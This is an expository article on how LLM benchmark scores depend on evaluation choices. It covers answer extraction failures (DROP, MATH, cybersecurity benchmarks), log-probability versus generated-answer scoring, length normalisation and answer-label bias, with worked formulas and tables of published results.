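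### How a program rejects a correct answer

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* gives the best step-by-step account of an extraction failure. It explains why most models on the company's leaderboard for open models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on everything else. DROP is a benchmark that asks questions about a paragraph and requires some further reasoning, such as counting or sorting. Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard in late 2023, after tracing conflicting MMLU scores to three different testing programs.

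DROP gives partial credit through an F1 score, which compares the words in the reply with those in the reference answer. If P is the share of the reply's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the reply, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one example, the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line, and then began inventing another passage about a census. The program processed this reply as follows:

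1. It split the text at ordinary spaces and a few other separators, but not at line breaks. "10" and the next word, "Passage:", therefore stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, which took the colon off that piece.
3. It converted every number to a standard decimal form. The reference answer became "10.0", but the piece containing "10" and "Passage" was not a number, so it stayed as it was.
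4. It cleaned up the remaining line breaks, which finally separated "10" from "passage". By then the number conversion was over.
5. It compared the two sets of words. The reply contained "10" and the reference contained "10.0", so nothing matched and the F1 score was 0.

A second fault was that the stop sequence was a full stop, so a model that tried to answer 12.25 could write only "12" before generation ended. A team from Zeno, working with Hugging Face, examined five models closely and found that none got a single decimal answer right.

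Ending replies at the first full stop also lowered the scores of models that imitated the prompt well. The prompt contained several sample passages with questions and answers, so a capable model would answer and then begin a plausible next passage, stopping only at its first full stop. The processed reply in the census example contains seven different words, so even if the program had recognised the 10, P would have been 1/7 and R 1, for an F1 of only 0.25. Hugging Face found that high-quality models that wrote long answers had lower scores.

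Hugging Face then re-scored the saved replies, keeping only the text before the first line break. The new scores correlated well with the models' averages on other benchmarks. This correlation is limited evidence, because DROP could test an ability on which models rank differently than they do on other benchmarks. The census example is stronger evidence, since 10 was the right answer.

But re-scoring can't recover text that the model never wrote. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the model had begun it correctly, but generation stopped at the decimal point. Hugging Face estimated that correcting the scores properly would require new replies for more than half the examples. The update that introduced the three new benchmarks had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP, so the company removed DROP from the leaderboard.

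The testing program had followed DROP's official code closely. Using an official procedure makes scores comparable with earlier ones but also reproduces its mistakes. The leaderboard's version of GSM8K had a similar problem. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that it ended generation at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

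### Re-evaluating 3,751 models

A later version of the leaderboard included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. Each prompt contained five worked examples that ended with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scoring program looked for this sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at all three steps.

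| Step | Answer | Result under the old program |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 1/9", without the required sentence | No answer found |
| Converting it | The equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read as 0 |
| Converting it | 100%, an interval or a matrix | No answer found |
| Comparing it | 0.333333, where the reference is 1/3 | Marked as different |
| Comparing it | k = 1, where the reference is 1 | Marked as different |

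Hugging Face replaced the program with one of its own, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to this version of the leaderboard. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 more problems marked correct. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because they usually put their answers inside a typesetting command for a box, which the old program couldn't read.

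These uneven gains changed the ranking. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics list, and models derived from Qwen held nearly all the places just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which also included other benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

A little arithmetic shows when an extraction error changes a ranking. Suppose a model answers a share a of the problems correctly, and the program recognises a share r of those correct answers. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, the measured score is

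score = a × r

If r is the same for every model, all scores fall in proportion and the ranking survives. Now suppose model A answers 80% correctly but the program recognises only half of its correct answers, while model B answers 60% correctly and the program recognises 90% of those. A scores 40% and B scores 54%. The better model falls behind whenever

r_A / r_B < a_B / a_A

Here the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.75, so the order reverses. The closer two models are in ability, the smaller the difference in r needed to reverse their order.

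The same formula applies to one model before and after training. If training teaches model A to end with the expected sentence, r could rise from 0.5 to 1 and its score from 40% to 80%, though it would solve no more problems than before. A developer who saved the replies could check for this by rescoring both sets with a more lenient program.

Math-Verify's results depend on its own rules too. It accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is fine for most purposes, but an examiner who wanted an exact answer would mark it wrong. Hugging Face gives examples of correct answers that the old program missed, but doesn't report how often the new one accepts wrong answers. Qwen and DeepSeek gained so much that lenient marking is unlikely to explain most of the increase, especially as Hugging Face began its investigation because Qwen's scores were much lower than its developers had reported.

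### Counting the answers that no program can read

Even a good extractor will find no answer in some replies, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. With C correct answers, V readable answers and N questions, the two common choices are C/V, which excludes those replies, and C/N, which counts them as wrong.

On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the weakness underlying a software flaw, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. CTI-Bench leaves unreadable replies out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0% (C/V). Berriche and colleagues counted all 1,000 questions, which lowered the score to 0.2% (C/N).

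Neither 100% nor 0.2% is a good estimate of what Gemma-4 knows about these flaws. The first was based on two answers, and the second counted 998 unreadable replies as mistakes. When the researchers reran the task under their own standard procedure, the model scored 70.9%.

On another benchmark, AthenaBench, nine of the ten models gave some unreadable answers when rating a flaw's severity. The released program ignored these answers. Giving them the worst possible mark lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points. Readers who saw only the original scores would not know that the program had ignored many of the replies.

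A model could also raise its C/V score, but not its C/N score, by giving readable answers only to easy questions. Berriche and colleagues therefore use C/N and recommend also reporting the share of unreadable replies. Readers need both numbers to tell a model that answers badly from one whose answers the program can't read.

### How much the rankings move

To see whether these problems affect comparisons between models, Berriche and colleagues built a standard procedure and applied it to all eight benchmarks. It used greedy decoding, higher length limits and no stop sequence, and a second language model extracted and marked each answer. The questions and reference answers stayed the same.

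They compared the original and standard rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. If d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, the ten models moved by 1, 5, 6, 6, 3, 5, 7, 3, 6 and 4 places. Their squares add up to 242, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 242)/990, or −0.47.

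| Benchmark | Average score, original | Average score, standard | Lowest and highest, standard | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 68.8% | 83.0% | 74.0–90.0% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 39.3% | 71.4% | 57.0–82.0% | 0.03 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0% | 58.3% | 50.6–75.3% | 0.42 |
| SecBench | 59.8% | 81.9% | 66.3–89.7% | 0.50 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7% | 47.0% | 37.5–55.4% | 0.64 |
| SECURE | 72.7% | 88.2% | 79.7–92.5% | 0.65 |
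| RedSage-Bench | 75.2% | 84.6% | 75.1–91.1% | 0.71 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4% | 92.3% | 85.2–96.2% | 0.73 |

Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, which suggests that the original procedures had consistently underrated it. On MMLU-CS, all four specialised cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places, so their original ranks would have given a company poor evidence for favouring one of them over a general model.

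The choice of questions doesn't explain these changes. Every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 random resamples of the questions. But part of the change in rankings probably reflects how close the models are. On CyberMetric, the original scores ran from 1.0% to 96.8%, while under the standard procedure all ten models fall within 11 points, so a difference of a few points can move a model several places.

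The comparison also can't show how much of the movement comes from extraction, because the standard procedure changed prompts, decoding, length limits and marking at the same time. That procedure is one of several reasonable ones, so its ranking can't be taken as the true order. It uses a language model to mark answers, although a second model agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts.

Across the benchmarks' 23 tasks, a single overall factor accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores, so most tasks separated strong models from weak ones in much the same way, though they disagreed about the exact order. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both include tasks on rating flaws and on identifying attackers, but their rankings of the same ten models on these tasks agreed only weakly, with Kendall's tau of 0.29 and 0.24.

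### A case where re-scoring changed almost nothing

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, and tests 15 open models on English and Korean questions. The prompts asked models to put their final answer inside the typesetting command for a box, and the scoring program at first marked a reply wrong if it found no answer in it.

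Extraction failed on 97.99% of the Korean replies from Gemma-3-4B, a small model, but on only 13.33% of its English ones. After the researchers improved the Korean extraction rules and re-scored every model's saved replies, the failure rate fell below 15% for every model, and to 1.14% for Gemma-3-4B. The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two.

The ranking barely changed, with a correlation between the old and new orders of 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 within each group of categories, such as subjects or skills. Most of the small difference came from Gemma-3-4B.

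This result fits the formula above. Twelve of the 15 models had put at least 87% of their Korean answers in a box, so the program could already recognise most of them and better rules could recover few more. The audit's median gap of 1.3 points between marking rules on RedSage-Bench also fits the formula. The leaderboard's mathematics test was different because whole families of models, some of them very good at mathematics, used a format the program couldn't read.

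Rank correlation can be high even when one model's score is seriously wrong. If one of 15 models rises two places and two others each drop one, ρ is still 0.989. The original Korean ranking could safely have been used to compare the 15 models as a group, but anyone using it to decide whether Gemma-3-4B could answer questions in Korean would have been badly misled.

The Korean result covers only a change in extraction rules, not the audit's changes to prompts and decoding. Two of the paper's tables are also hard to reconcile. One lists 43.4% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies as having no answer in the box and none that the extraction rules could find, while the other gives the 1.14% after the improvement. The first table may describe an earlier set of rules, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

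### Whether following the format is part of the ability

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* defends its original scoring, which counted unreadable answers as wrong, by arguing that a model that ignores an instruction in Korean has partly failed at Korean. Gemma-3-4B's results support this argument, since the model received the same instruction in both languages and usually followed it in English. But its low Korean score mixed its ability to follow instructions in Korean with how well it knew the answers.

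Berriche and colleagues looked for signs that their eight benchmarks were meant to test formatting and found none, so their standard procedure ignores it. Hugging Face similarly objects to the old mathematics program because it penalised answers for their format when the aim was to measure mathematics. Ignoring format is reasonable for these purposes, and also for a student, who can find the answer anywhere in the reply. But a business that feeds a model's answers straight into other software needs the right format every time, because it can't use a correct answer in the wrong place.

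Format instructions can also change what the model writes, and then no extraction rule can repair the result. CyberMetric's prompt shows the required format as "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models responded incorrectly. Gemma-4 copied the X, Primus-Merged continued the instructions, and the other two produced mostly empty replies. One of those two, Foundation-Sec, scored 1.0%, while the median among the unaffected models was 91.9%. Removing the placeholder restored valid replies from all four.

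AthenaBench's task of identifying attack techniques combines both problems. The program reads only the last line of a reply, so a model can name the right techniques in its reasoning and still lose marks by leaving them out of that line. When the researchers compared a plain prompt, a prompt with examples and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, scores differed by up to 40 points, with a median difference of 7. Each prompt produced new replies, so these figures don't separate correct answers that the program missed from answers that the prompt made better or worse.

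## Does an answer option's probability measure knowledge or wording?

Log-probability scoring avoids answer extraction because the model doesn't generate an answer. But it measures the probability of each option's exact wording, so the score reflects the test author's phrasing as well as the model's knowledge.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may favour "Bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list. Probability that goes to "Bathtub" can't go to "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong but common word such as "Puddle" may get a higher probability. The paper calls this problem surface form competition, and it is the same one that split Canberra's probability among three wordings.

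In another of their examples, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option reads "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, although the model's knowledge of the two countries hasn't changed.

### Dividing by a neutral prompt

The correction that Holtzman and colleagues propose measures how much the question raises an option's probability:

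score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short text that suits the task but contains no question, such as "? the answer is:". Suppose a model gives two options these probabilities:

| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 |

B has the higher raw probability, but A scores higher after the correction because the question made A twenty times as probable and B only twice as probable. The correction doesn't change the model, which would still write B two and a half times as often as A.

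By Bayes' rule, the ratio can also be turned round. For a question x,

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every option, so ranking the options by this ratio amounts to ranking them by how probable each one makes the question. The model then scores the same string, the question, for every option, and different wordings of an answer no longer compete.

The researchers tested this idea on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. The researchers then reversed the item and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". This method picked the right answer, 3 AM. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original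 order, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed order stayed at about −12.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than the correction. Their COPA totals support this less clearly than the single item does. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, reversing the questions raised raw-probability accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, while correcting the scores on the original questions raised it by 2.9 points. For the largest GPT-3 model, reversal lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction raised it to 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide some of the benefit. The correction may also help for reasons unrelated to competition.

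With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction came first or tied for first on ten of 16 question sets. It did so on at least as large a share of the sets with every smaller model. The table shows five of the sets for the largest model, including two on which the correction did badly.

| Questions | Raw probability | Mean log-probability per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
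| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

HellaSwag's wrong endings came from GPT-2, and many are strange even without the context. A low probability is therefore good evidence that an ending is wrong, and dividing by the neutral-prompt probability removes much of that evidence. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so an option's general probability helps identify them too. Whether the correction removes noise or useful information therefore depends on how the test's options were written.

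### Long and short options

Evaluators more often adjust for length. Suppose one option has two tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, and another has five tokens at −0.6 each.

| Option | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | −2 | −1 |
| Five tokens | −3 | −0.6 |

Scoring an answer option by the sum of its token log-probabilities tends to favor shorter options, because each extra token usually lowers the total. Taking the mean removes this length penalty, but it can favor longer options that contain easily predicted tokens. For example, "thesis" is almost certain after "photosyn", so it raises the option's mean whether or not the model knows the answer.

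Holtzman and colleagues offer a reason why dividing by length often works. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common. An answer's length in tokens therefore roughly measures how rare the answer is in general, so dividing by length may approximate their correction with less computation.

A character count doesn't depend on the tokeniser, but dividing an answer's log-probability by it can favour an option just because it is longer. Suppose a model answering a yes/no question from BoolQ gives "yes" a probability of 0.46 and "no" 0.54. "No" wins on raw probability, but "yes" wins after the division because it has one more letter. *OLMES* reports that this adjustment slightly raised some models' BoolQ scores and describes the gain as accidental.

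The standard's developers compared the methods on 15 base models. Dividing by characters gave the best score on HellaSwag for all 15, and the neutral-prompt correction gave the best score on OpenBookQA for all 15. *OLMES* therefore fixes one method for each dataset:

- the neutral-prompt correction for three datasets with unusually worded answers
- division by characters for five
- no adjustment for BoolQ, and for WinoGrande, where every option has the same ending to score and the choice makes no difference

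On average, these choices come within about a point of the best method for each model. The developers made most of them by looking for the highest accuracy, but higher accuracy is weak evidence that a method measures knowledge better, because the method may just suit the way the right answers are worded. Still, a rule fixed in advance stops model developers from choosing whichever method gives their own model the highest score.

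### More probability on the options doesn't always help

Holtzman and colleagues inferred competition from changes in accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, instead measured how much room a model leaves for it. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options to get a total M. Other wordings can have taken at most 1 − M. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading options, competition can't have changed the model's choice when

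1 − M < p₁ − p₂

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 0.45, so competition between wordings could not have changed the choice. For the capital of Australia, "Sydney" has 0.40 and "Canberra" has 0.35. The remaining 0.25 is larger than the 0.05 gap between them, so competition could have changed the choice. It did, because the remainder all belonged to longer wordings of "Canberra".

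An evaluator can raise M by listing the options in the prompt and adding a worked example. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six models with questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. With lettered options and one worked example, M came close to 100% for every model. For instruction-tuned models with two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers.

If competition had been the main limit on accuracy, accuracy should have risen with M. It did for Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose accuracy and M had rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.00 on the three datasets. But two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when M was lowest, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.91. The researchers suggest that these models did best with the bare question because it was closest to the ordinary text prediction they learned in training.

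They also separated the effect of the options from that of the question. On MMLU, showing a model the options without any question raised M from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised M by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12 points. The total probability on the options mostly reflects whether the model can tell which strings count as answers. Its knowledge of the subject shows up in how it divides that probability among the options.

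The neutral-prompt correction always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the options. When the prompt included them, the correction generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which did best with that format. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend the bare question with the correction for base models, and lettered options without the correction for instruction-tuned models. They had no pair of models that differed only in instruction tuning, so they couldn't show that tuning caused the difference. All six models date from 2022 or earlier.

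### The MMLU dispute of 2023

LLaMA's MMLU scores were unexpectedly low on Hugging Face's 2023 leaderboard, where Falcon-40B ranked above LLaMA-65B. To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight models through three evaluation programs: the original from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI. The Harness scored each option's letter and text together.

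The two methods that score letters can disagree even when the model's probabilities are the same. If an unrelated word is more probable than any letter, the original program can still give the model a point for ranking the right letter above the others, but HELM can't, because it scores the answer the model generates.

All three prompts listed the options and normally began with five worked examples. But the Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", and the original program left out the word "Question".

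| Model | Original (letter probabilities) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness (whole answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

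Like LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B changed places. Falcon-7B was nearly ten points behind LLaMA-7B under letter probabilities but slightly ahead under whole-answer scoring.

The size of LLaMA-65B's drop in score under whole-answer scoring is puzzling. By the chain rule, the log-probability of a whole answer is the log-probability of its letter plus that of the text given the letter. Because the prompt already showed each text beside its letter, a strong model should have predicted the text with near certainty once given the letter. Whole-answer scoring would then have ranked the options much as letter scoring did.

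A software fault may explain part of the loss. In the leaderboard's discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users blamed the way the Harness turned the prompt and answer into tokens, and one noted that the problem seemed to affect only LLaMA models. This fits the scores, since the three larger LLaMA models lost between 9 and 15 points under the Harness, while Falcon-40B lost 3. Hugging Face's article mentions tokenisation only as one of the details that can matter. According to the thread, LLaMA's scores looked normal after the Harness's maintainers accepted two changes to the program. The choice of program did reverse a ranking, but the possible fault weakens the evidence that whole-answer scoring caused the reversal.

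Two programs can also give the same model different scores when they use the same kind of readout. One user in the thread cited a program that, like HELM, had models generate their answers, but it gave Falcon-40B 49%, eight points below its HELM score. Hugging Face later updated the leaderboard with corrected results.

### Why weak models do better on whole answers

The models in the bottom three rows of the table scored about 26% when judged by letter probabilities, barely above guessing, and about 34% when judged by whole answers. A fault specific to LLaMA can't explain these results.

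To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then find the letter beside it. On four-option questions, a model that knew every answer but couldn't match answers to letters would score about 25%. Scoring the full text of each answer depends less on this matching skill, because some of what the model knows can show up in the probability of the text.

A strong model can easily match letters to options, and the letters are all equally short. Scoring the option text instead mainly adds noise, because every token affects the score, including those in awkward phrasing that has nothing to do with the question. In the cloze format, where the prompt leaves out the options, the model also can't compare them or interpret an option like "none of the above".

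*OLMES* reports that OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance on MMLU when answering by letter until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already above chance. Its letter scores then rose well above its cloze scores, which levelled off. Much of that jump came from learning to answer with letters, so the letter scores alone could make it look as if the model had suddenly learned MMLU's 57 subjects.

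The same divide appears between models. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 base models scored near chance with letters and above chance with the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with the cloze format, so its error rate was nearly five times as high when the prompt omitted the options.

Comparing published scores without checking the format can therefore be misleading. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze format for ARC Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. In Meta's own results, which scored answer letters, the figures were 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

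*OLMES* tests every model in both formats on each dataset and keeps the higher score. This avoids penalising small models that can't yet use answer letters, while still measuring what stronger models can do. But two scores in the same column may then come from different formats. Taking the higher score also inflates results slightly by chance, though by less than a point on average with 1,000 questions. Readers still need both scores to tell whether a model has learned facts or a format.

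### The effect of the labels

Letter scoring has a wording problem too, because models assign higher probability to some letters and positions regardless of the answers' content. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) ranked 11 models on MMLU by letter probabilities and then made small changes to the test. Replacing the letters with rare symbols, always putting the right answer in position B, or switching to cloze scoring moved models by up to eight places. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth with rare symbols and with cloze scoring. Slightly rewording the instructions had little effect on the ranking.

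Always putting the right answer first had an even larger effect on Llama 2 7B. It scored 41.8% on the ordinary test, the lowest of the eleven models, but 66.4%, narrowly the highest, when the right answer was always A. When the right answer was always D, it scored 23.4%. These results show how much of a letter's probability can come from a bias toward that letter, though nobody would use such a test to compare models. The scores of Yi-34B, the strongest model on the ordinary test, varied much less, from 66.2% to 78.1%.

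Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, which lists the options in the prompt but scores the full text of each one, divided by its length. This reduced the models' bias towards particular positions but usually lowered accuracy. The cloze format nearly removes the bias because the prompt doesn't list the options, but accuracy also tended to be low. The researchers say that hybrid scoring doesn't make rankings fully stable. It also brings back the problems of wording and length that scoring only the option letters avoids.

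The labels still matter in newer models. Some software now uses option probabilities directly to decide things such as whether a passage answers a question. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi (2026) compared several designs for this, including one that reads the probabilities of answer labels. He trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with capital letters as the labels, then changed only the labels when testing it on Belebele, a set of 900 reading questions with four options each.

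| Answer codes at test time | Accuracy on Belebele |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | 76.1% |
| Number words | 72.3% |
| Lowercase letters | 67.4% |
| Symbols | 59.3% |

The passages and questions were the same each time, so reading ability doesn't explain the 16.8-point range. Some of it arises because the model had trained only with capital letters. To check this, Rastogi trained a separate copy with lowercase codes. It reached 69.2% on Belebele with those codes, about seven points below the model trained and tested with capitals, although the two did equally well on the kinds of questions they had trained on. Rastogi attributes the remaining advantage to Qwen's original training text, from which the model had already learned to use capital letters as answers. Each version was trained only once, so a repeat might change the smaller gaps.

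### What evaluation software does by default

The default scoring method depends on the test. According to Alzahrani and colleagues, by early 2024 the Harness compared the log-probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU. For ARC Challenge, their baseline was cloze scoring, which was then common for that test. Two multiple-choice scores reported side by side could therefore come from different scoring methods. For tests that score the text of the options, the Harness also offered "acc_norm", the accuracy after dividing each option's log-probability by its length in characters.

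The Allen Institute for AI developed *OLMES* and uses it to evaluate its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tests each base model in both formats on ten multiple-choice datasets and reports the better result. These defaults apply mainly to base models. An instruction-tuned model's most probable letter may differ from the answer it would write.

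## Do scored and generated answers agree in large, instruction-tuned models?

Work from 2026 on models larger and newer than the Llama 2 chat models finds close agreement between scored and generated answers in some cases and gaps of more than 40 points in others. Some earlier results suggest that the choice between scoring and generation matters less as models improve. In the Llama 2 chat models, the first token and the written answer disagreed on 66% of survey questions in the smallest model but only 13% in the largest. If this trend had continued in every case, evaluators could use whichever method takes less compute.

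### Ranking statements and answering questions

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of reading answers from 95 open models with about 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters. It uses 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, including MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. The models include base and instruction-tuned versions but no reasoning models.

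For the first readout, the prompt listed the options and included an instruction to reply with a letter. The model generated at most 15 tokens with greedy decoding, and a regular expression was used to search the output for the answer.

For the second, the researchers had another language model turn every option into a statement. The question "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is…", followed by one of the options. The model being tested saw each statement alone, without the question or the other options. The researchers then calculated the statement's perplexity from its N tokens:

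perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

A lower perplexity means that the tokens are more probable on average. The statement with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer.

Accuracy from ranking statements rose slowly with model size, stayed within a fairly narrow range, and changed little with instruction tuning. Accuracy on the prompted questions often started lower in small models but rose steeply, and large models did far better when prompted. Prompting overtook ranking at a considerably smaller model size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Overtaking ranking also took larger models on SciQ, a set of science questions on which ranking statements already gave 65–85% accuracy, than on OpenBookQA.

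This fits the earlier grammar results, in which small models did better when researchers measured sentence probabilities and large ones did better when prompted for an answer. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express its existing preferences as the kind of answer requested. They point out that most models gave their first and second choices nearly the same perplexity, so the underlying preference looked weak even when the prompted answer was right.

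A small difference in perplexity can reflect a strong preference. Suppose two statements share 15 tokens and end in different one-token answers, one of them seven times as probable as the other. The log-probabilities differ by about 1.95. Averaging over the 16 tokens reduces this to 0.12, so the two perplexities differ by only 13%. Like any average over tokens, perplexity can also favour a longer but less probable answer if its tokens are easy to predict.

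Bondielli and colleagues used two language models to check a sample of the statements. The models rated 99% as keeping the meaning of the original question and answer, and one model rated the statements for 95% of the sampled questions as having matching structures. However, the researchers' length check compared each statement with its own question and answer, not with the competing statements. They also did not correct for answers that are common regardless of the question, and they acknowledge that different wordings may still compete for probability. Some of the plateau in statement accuracy may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from a limit on what large models know.

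### Scoring the options inside the question

In a control experiment on 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues again scored probabilities, but this time they put the question and all the options in the prompt and scored each option as a continuation. Accuracy now rose with model size about as steeply as it did for prompted answers, and the two slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58).

| Readout | What the model sees | Accuracy as models grow |
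|---|---|---|
| Generated answer | The question and all the options | Rises steeply |
| Option probabilities | The question and all the options | Rises about as steeply |
| Statement perplexity | One statement at a time | Rises slowly |

"Log-probability scoring" therefore covers two measurements that behave very differently, one with the answer options in the prompt and one without. Listing the options affected the trend more than having the model write its answer. *OLMES* reports consistent results, with Llama 3 70B doing far better on hard science questions when the prompt listed the options, although both scores came from log-probabilities.

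The two readouts can show similar trends without being interchangeable for a particular model. Across the 51 models, the correlation between option scoring and prompted accuracy was only 0.54, and part of that correlation reflects size, since larger models tend to do better under both. A researcher studying how ability grows with size could probably use either readout, but someone choosing between two models of similar size would need the readouts to match more closely.

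### A small lead that changes sides

When two models are close, the evaluation method can change which one scores higher. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, tested two base models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on MMLU. OLMo was 0.20 points ahead when they compared the likelihoods of the answer options, but Qwen was 2.90 points ahead when the models wrote out their reasoning and then an answer.

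The lead under scoring is too small to mean much, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives each model's score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. The result is better described as a tie under scoring and a modest lead for Qwen under generation.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to training text. They think a model trained on many question-and-answer pairs learns how to produce answers as well as learning facts, and that scoring doesn't measure this extra skill. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because Qwen's developers don't publish the composition of their training data. The researchers also have a stake in it, since question-and-answer text made up 30% of the material in the second-to-last stage of training their own model and 70% in the last. If they are right, generation should favour that model.

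A simpler explanation is that the models could reason before answering only in the generated readout, and Qwen may gain more from reasoning than OLMo. A third run in which both models generated a letter immediately would test this. If Qwen's lead disappeared, reasoning would explain the lead better than the act of writing an answer would.

Qin and colleagues consider generated answers the better match for chatbots and likelihood scores the better match for software that uses a model to rank things. They advise reporting both for base models.

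### Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6

Far larger gaps appear in instruction-tuned models from 2026. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the audit of cybersecurity tests by Berriche and colleagues, compares the two readouts on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% under log-probability scoring and 45.7% under generation, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Gemma-4 therefore leads by 27 points under log-probability scoring but trails by 40 under generation.

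These figures don't include the zero that Qwen3.6 received when generation stopped at the first line break, because the researchers removed that stop sequence before this comparison. The generated scores still depend on the rest of the original procedure. The last column below averages the five task scores from the audit's standard procedure, which changed the prompts and length limits and had a second model read the answers.

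| Model | Log-probability | Generation, original procedure | Generation, standard procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.1% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.2% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Foundation-Sec | 74.4% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Primus-Merged | 73.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |

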